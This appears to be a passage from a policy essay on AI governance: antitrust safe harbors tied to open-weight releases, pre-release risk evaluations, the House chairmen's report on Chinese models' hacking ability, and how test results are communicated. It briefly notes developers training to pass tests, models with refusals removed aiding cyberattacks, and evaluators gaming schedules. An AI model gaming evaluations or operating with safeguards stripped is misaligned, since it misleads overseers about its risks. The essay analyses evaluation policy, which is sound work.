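The leading American AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes granting this protection on two conditions. Each company would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, and each model would first have to pass independent risk evaluations.

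Felstead (2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies from testing models together, sharing information and pooling resources, even when this clearly benefits the public. Competitors in a partnership could compare test methods with fairly low legal risk, but if they agreed to delay their releases until all of them were ready, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal restriction of output.

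The schedule is the weak part of the proposal. A company that has promised a release by June will press evaluators to pass its model in May, so Congress would need to let companies postpone a release after a failed test without losing the protection. Congress would also have to decide who sets the pass mark and who chooses the evaluators. The testing could be done in a shared test environment, as long as the companies seeking protection had no vote on the result.

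The trade would not protect developers from lawsuits by people their models harm, which is probably wise. Reviewing another proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that liability for severe harms, without a blanket safe harbor, is the backstop for a developer's other obligations. The trade also leaves out a small company that publishes open models but does not want to cooperate with its rivals, since it has no use for antitrust protection.

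Hedlin instead proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards for performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. This would help with the shortage of capital, but such large rewards would also give developers a strong incentive to train for the test. The safety standard would therefore need secret questions and tests of each model with its refusals removed.

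### What lawmakers can do with results

Lawmakers need trends across many models, because models become outdated faster than laws can pass and a single test is therefore rarely much use. NTIA recommended in 2024 that the government collect evidence about open models, compare it with thresholds of concern, and then decide whether to act. It also wanted criteria for choosing which models to test before their developers published the weights. By contrast, the 2026 framework reportedly limits pre-release testing to closed models.

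Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for a mandatory review of every frontier model before its release in the United States. Such a law could disappoint, as the Institute for Security and Technology shows in its review of one proposal. CAISI would have to evaluate each model but could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's staff and equipment.

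The House chairmen's report relies partly on test results. It cites an American developer's finding in September that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in hacking. However, the five-month gap in their example falls within UK AISI's existing estimate.

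Among other steps, the chairmen recommend building American alternatives, finding out which models organizations are running, sharing information about threats, and barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Origin is a reasonable concern for buyers, since the chairmen warn that ordinary evaluations may miss some differences in how these models behave. But origin is a poor guide to what an attacker can do, because an American open model with its refusals removed is just as useful for breaking into a bank's systems. To reduce that danger, lawmakers need rules based on what a model can do in tests, whichever country it comes from.

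### How failure shows

A result is likely to go unused if it isn't addressed to someone who can act on it. A statement such as "This model poses elevated cyber risk" doesn't show readers what to do. It would be better to tell hosts which three variants contain malicious code, buyers to keep the model away from payment systems, and defenders which kind of flaw the model exploits most often. The partners could record who received each warning and publish the recipients' responses after 60 days. If most recipients never replied, the partners would know that they were sending results to the wrong people or in the wrong form.

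People may also read a result as a certificate of safety. A company makes this mistake when it advertises that its product "passed", or applies the original model's score to a variant that nobody tested. The accord's audits carry the same risk, because an outside auditor will check whether a company's controls work, and that is no evidence of how a published model behaves without them.

"The model did not complete the attack in 50 attempts with these settings" is harder to misuse than "safe", especially beside a note that the true success rate could still be as high as 7%. Each result should also have an expiry date, perhaps six months after the test, and expire sooner if somebody publishes a much stronger variant of the model or a better attack method.
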